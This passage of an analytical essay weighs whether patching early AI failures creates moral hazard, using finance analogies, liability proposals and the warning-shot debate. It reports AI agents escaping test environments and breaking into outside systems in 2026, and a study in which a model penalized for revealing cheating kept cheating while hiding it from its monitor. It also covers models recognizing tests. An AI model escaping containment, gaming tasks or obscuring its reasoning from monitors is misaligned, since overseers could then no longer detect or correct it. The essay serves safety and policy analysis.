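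OpenAI also did things that a company bent on secrecy would have avoided. It found the Medicare incident by searching the records of billions of its own test and training runs. On 16 September it disclosed six more incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). But it set up that framework only after Hugging Face had reported an intrusion from outside. The evidence for premise 1 is good if "smoothing over" means late and partial disclosure, and weaker if it means deliberate concealment.

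### Trust and permissions after a smooth record

Users could become too optimistic about AI, much as lenders do about loans. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested something close to this in 1993. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored it for malfunctions. For some, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, and for others its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, the people with the constant system were much worse at noticing what it missed. This happened whether its reliability was high or low, so people seem to have stopped looking because the system had become predictable. Patching an AI system's occasional odd behaviour may likewise make its users less alert.

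Failures that do no harm can be reassuring too. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely storm. Those who learned that earlier rovers had come through similar storms undamaged took the risk more often, although the odds were the same. Both experiments support the weak claim, but neither measures how much users overtrust AI agents.

The permissions people give AI agents are like risk limits that loosen in quiet markets. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so many of them had switched from approving every step to watching and stepping in. People who never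 came to trust the agent had probably stopped using it, which would raise the second figure even if nobody changed their behaviour.

A company might also widen permissions on the basis of recent incident counts. Suppose it tolerates recorded losses of 20 a month. Its agent makes 20 small mistakes a month, which cost 1 each. Once in a hundred months it also makes a serious mistake that costs 500, or 5 a month on average, but this happens too rarely to appear in the count. Then the developer supplies a fix that cuts the small mistakes to 5 a month. The company gives the agent access to four times as much money and data, so every mistake costs four times as much:

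| Average monthly loss | Small mistakes | Serious mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| After the fix, same permissions | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| After the fix, wider permissions | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Wider permissions, if the fix also prevented three-quarters of serious mistakes | 20 | 5 | 25 |

The third row is a small example of the volatility paradox, and its losses more than cancel the benefit of the fix. In the fourth row, the company loses no more than it did at the start and has an agent that does much more work. The monthly count is 20 in both rows, so the company cannot use it to tell which row it is in. It would have to know whether the small and serious mistakes had the same cause.

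### Liability limits and public backstops

The third route is expected rescue. An AI company might expect the public to save it from commercial failure or to bear the cost of an accident.

Government rescue of AI companies became a political issue in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal guarantee could help pay for the company's chips. She soon withdrew the remark. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, arguing that the United States had at least five leading AI developers and that others would take the place of any that failed. His promise is believable if one company fails because of its own mistakes, but less so if all of them have borrowed on the same expectations and get into trouble together, which is when governments rescue banks.

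Altman also rejected guarantees for his company's investments. But he had told an interviewer that the government would end up as the insurer of last resort for AI. He later explained that he meant catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack, that only a government could deal with. Such a guarantee needs no law, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth and the public bears the rest of any loss.

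If a company worth 100 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing damage of 10,000, the average damage is 10, but the company's average loss is only 0.1 because it can lose no more than 100. The threat of being sued therefore gives it a reason to spend no more than 0.1 on preventing the accident. The gap is far larger than for the bank with insured deposits, whose owners lose everything half the time.

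In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. Suppose the expected harm from the catastrophe is 10, and the chance of a related small failure is one in five. Extra damages of 50 for that failure would make the company's average payment 10, equal to the risk it creates. An early failure would then cost its developer far more than the harm it did, which is the opposite of smoothing it over. Courts would have to decide which small failures are related to which catastrophes, and how likely the catastrophes are.

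Heavy damages also give a company a reason to hide small failures. If damages are 50 and outsiders would discover a hidden failure half the time, hiding it costs the company 25 on average, while reporting it costs 50. Legislators could reduce the damages for companies that report promptly, but those companies would then pay too little for the risks they take. Legislators could instead punish concealment, but in this example a company caught hiding a failure would have to pay 100 in total, everything it is worth, just to make hiding as costly on average as reporting.

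In American aviation, pilots send reports of unsafe events to NASA, and the regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. Australia is considering some similar protection for companies that report AI incidents on time, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

In 1957 the US Congress capped what the owners of nuclear plants would owe after an accident and required them to carry insurance. Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar cap for developers of the most advanced AI. They would have to buy insurance and would be liable without proof of carelessness, for near-catastrophes as well as catastrophes. Trout expects insurers to inspect the companies and press for stricter rules, as they did in the nuclear industry.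 For losses too large for private insurers, his *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government provide the cover and charge each developer a fee that rises with its risk, as estimated from surveys of experts. Developers would then pay for a guarantee that is now unspoken. But the experts would have no record of AI catastrophes on which to base their estimates.

In 2026 the developers' legal costs from these incidents looked small. Under the Californian suit, each defendant could owe $2,500 per violation, or $200,000 for 80 violations, though a court could count violations differently. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to remove the alleged danger, which could cost much more. Australian police had opened no investigation into the Medicare break-in because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the government did not expect OpenAI to face consequences.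 A moral-hazard argument also has to show that low penalties led developers to take more risk. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic ran riskier tests because they expected others to bear the loss, and a simpler explanation is that they underestimated what their agents could do.

### Fixes that hide the problem

Engineers design every part of an airliner, so investigators can usually trace a crash to a part or a procedure. Developers instead train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers improve. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for halting the most advanced AI development, a developer whose model misbehaves cannot find the faulty part, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The supplement gives the example of flattery. In August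 2025 chatbots still told users what they wanted to hear, months after widely reported cases that had ended in psychosis and suicide.

Retraining can stop the failures a developer detects without removing their cause. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 situations and the developer's monitoring detects 80 of them. Monitoring will detect nothing afterward whether retraining removed the cause of all 100 or only the 80 detected cases. In the second case, the model still misbehaves in the other 20 situations, and the developer has lost the evidence that pointed to them.

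An experiment supports the worse possibility. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and a second model, the monitor, could detect the cheating by reading this reasoning. The researchers then penalized the first model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Light penalties helped, but under heavier ones the model kept cheating and its reasoning no longer revealed the intention, so the record improved while the monitor became useless. This is the clearest evidence for the information half of premise 2, though it comes from one kind of task.

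By late 2026, according to its *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI was combining several kinds of evidence. After finding a failure, it often builds a fixed set of tests for it and runs them on each new model. It also tracks signs of misbehaviour during training, which help it decide whether to continue, and uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour deliberately. Like an examination of a bank that has received support, this last method can recover information without waiting for someone to get hurt.

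Fixed tests have their own weakness, because a model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The tests therefore made these models look worse on this point than they were, although one would expect recognizing a test to make a model look better.

Evidence for premise 3 is thin. The best case is OpenAI, which tightened the security of its test environments after the Hugging Face break-in. California alleges that on 20 September another agent got out during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. Nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape, until people intervened. The fix was therefore incomplete, but OpenAI detected this escape within minutes, whereas it took weeks to find the Medicare break-in,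 and the escape did much less damage than the one in July. One summer at one company isn't enough to show whether patching made the next failure worse or better than it would otherwise have been.

### Where the comparison with finance fails

In finance, Gropp and colleagues could see from market prices, in this case bond yields, that the German savings banks' guarantee had mattered. But a rise in the risk of an AI accident may barely affect AI companies' share prices, because their investors care mainly about sales. Insurance premiums might reflect that risk better, but in late 2025 several American insurers were asking regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

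Finance also has long records. Danielsson and colleagues studied 259 banking crises, and several of their results were still uncertain. The public record of break-ins by AI agents covers little more than a year and comes mostly from one company, which may have reported a third of its cases.

A banking crisis ends, and output usually grows again. Some researchers fear an AI catastrophe that would be permanent, because a system much more capable than people had taken control or killed them. That possibility changes the calculation in premise 4. Suppose smoothing over saves 50 in small losses, and the catastrophe would cost 1,000,000. Smoothing over then does more harm than good if it raises the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 20,000. If it lowers the chance by one in 20,000, the total benefit is 100, twice the saving in small losses. Whether smoothing over raises or lowers the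 chance of catastrophe therefore matters far more than the size of the small losses, and no available data could detect a change of one in 20,000.

Small AI failures may have different causes from large ones. Even among American banks, closing the worst performers of 1998 would have removed fewer than half of the worst performers of 2007–08. The supplement to the book argues that the overlap will be much smaller for AI, because a system capable of destroying humanity would not make the clumsy mistakes that produce small disasters. A terrorist's misuse of a chatbot would reveal little about a system that deceives its developers.

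This objection is usually made against relying on small failures as a warning, but it also weakens the case against smoothing them over. If small failures contain no information about large ones, hiding them removes no warning of large ones. The harm would then have to come from misplaced trust, if people wrongly took a good record on small matters as evidence about large ones.

New models can make old lessons obsolete. The banks that survived a capital shortage stayed cautious for ten years or more, and a bank is still mostly the same business ten years later. AI developers replace their models within months, and a test environment realistic enough for one generation may be obviously artificial to the next. Lessons about institutions last longer. Whatever model it is training, a company still needs an automatic way to stop a run and someone to call when its agent breaks into a ministry's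 computers.

### The debate on warning shots

In the debate about AI, a warning shot is a failure that does limited harm and moves people to act against a larger danger. The argument that early AI failures should not be smoothed over because people learn from them relies to some extent on warning shots.

On one view, accidents are most useful for what engineers can learn from them. An accident gives researchers a detailed, real failure to try to reproduce under controlled conditions. Air safety improved this way, and engineers could not have foreseen every fault before aircraft flew. People who hold this view tend to doubt that a pause in development would make AI safe, because safety researchers would run out of real failures to study. They have little reason to oppose containing an accident, but strong reasons to oppose secrecy and superficial fixes.

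The supplement to the book answers with an example from spaceflight. In 1967 a cabin fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts on the ground. NASA's engineers understood every component, identified the probable causes and rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. The engineers could learn from the disaster because their design had been nearly right. The supplement compares AI developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury is poisoning them. This comparison may be too harsh for the incidents of 2026, since some of their causes, such as weak barriers and missing alarms, were ordinary security faults that engineers could identify and repair. It applies better to the question of why the agents tried to get out.

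Some campaigners for a halt to AI development warn their allies not to hope for a small disaster. They argue that people treat an event as a warning only if they already know what it would mean and what to do next. If an AI system running hospital equipment caused deaths in several cities, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update. By the time investigators found the common cause, most people would have settled on an explanation or lost interest, and they would worry less about the next case because it would seem familiar. The campaigners conclude that they have to persuade people before a disaster happens.

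Others have tried to spell out the conditions that a successful warning shot would have to meet. It must happen before it is too late to respond. It must be sudden, shocking and worse than people expected, and they must blame AI for it. It must also turn them against further development, and a workable policy must be ready. Few of the usual candidates meet all of these conditions:

- A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI would be shocking enough. But scientists may never establish where the virus came from, and governments would probably want more AI to develop vaccines.
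- A cyberattack on the power or water supply would be easier to trace, but many people already expect one, and the obvious response is to buy AI for defence.
- Armies that saw AI win battles would want more of it.

Whether an incident works as a warning seems to depend more on how much it disrupts daily life than on its technical seriousness. The 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours got little attention outside the security profession. The 2021 attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the American southeast, never reached the pipeline's controls, but it caused queues at petrol stations and drew in the White House. On this analysis, a successful warning may never come, so waiting for one is a mistake.

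A warning can also push people in the wrong direction. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans responded by racing the Soviets, and the National Science Foundation's budget tripled within two years. An AI failure that looked like a rival country's success could set off a similar race.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They would rather make society resilient to failures than try to prevent a single catastrophe in advance. If they are right, society doesn't have to heed any particular warning, because there will be many. But trial and error works when errors are survivable and corrections come faster than new dangers, and people who want to halt AI development doubt that either condition will hold.

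The older case for pessimism was that a dangerous AI would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so there would be no warning. The incidents of 2026 count somewhat against this. Developers replace models quickly and the models' abilities are uneven, so some of them fail in visible and clumsy ways. But the agents in these incidents were apparently trying to finish their assigned tasks, so we can't infer from their failures how a system with reasons to hide would behave.

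### What had changed by December 2026

On 26 August, OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot". The break-in meets several of the conditions, since it was sudden and the developer accepted responsibility. It did little to disrupt ordinary life but drew a larger response than the pessimists would have predicted.

The companies acted first. Axios reported that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. After the escape of 20 September, it paused training of its latest models until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press. By December it was writing about safety tests for a newer model, GPT-6.2, so the interruption to new releases seems to have been fairly short.

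Altman had also pledged on 12 September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organizations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organizations but argued that the agreements fell short of the pledge. One of the four, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published findings, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than those of the tests that the big European banks passed in 2010, because the examiner does not have to present its examination as complete.

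American governments mostly used the powers they already had. In August fifteen states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's suit followed. The major AI companies signed a non-binding White House agreement on responsible development. A 2025 California law already required large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state, but it covers a loss of control mainly when someone is killed or injured, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Break-ins like those of 2026 could easily fall outside it.

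Australia went further, over an incident that its prime minister described as minor. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a new regulator that could examine models and impose penalties. Officials are also considering making it a crime to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system. A parliamentary committee separately asked for independent safety audits and firm deadlines for reporting incidents, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. But the review only asks officials to consider compulsory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that it creates no duty to report and sets no starting date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

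Until then, Australian law lets companies decide whether to disclose a break-in by one of their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. They have reason to want one, because a company that discloses its failures while its rivals stay silent looks like the most dangerous of them and may attract the first lawsuit.
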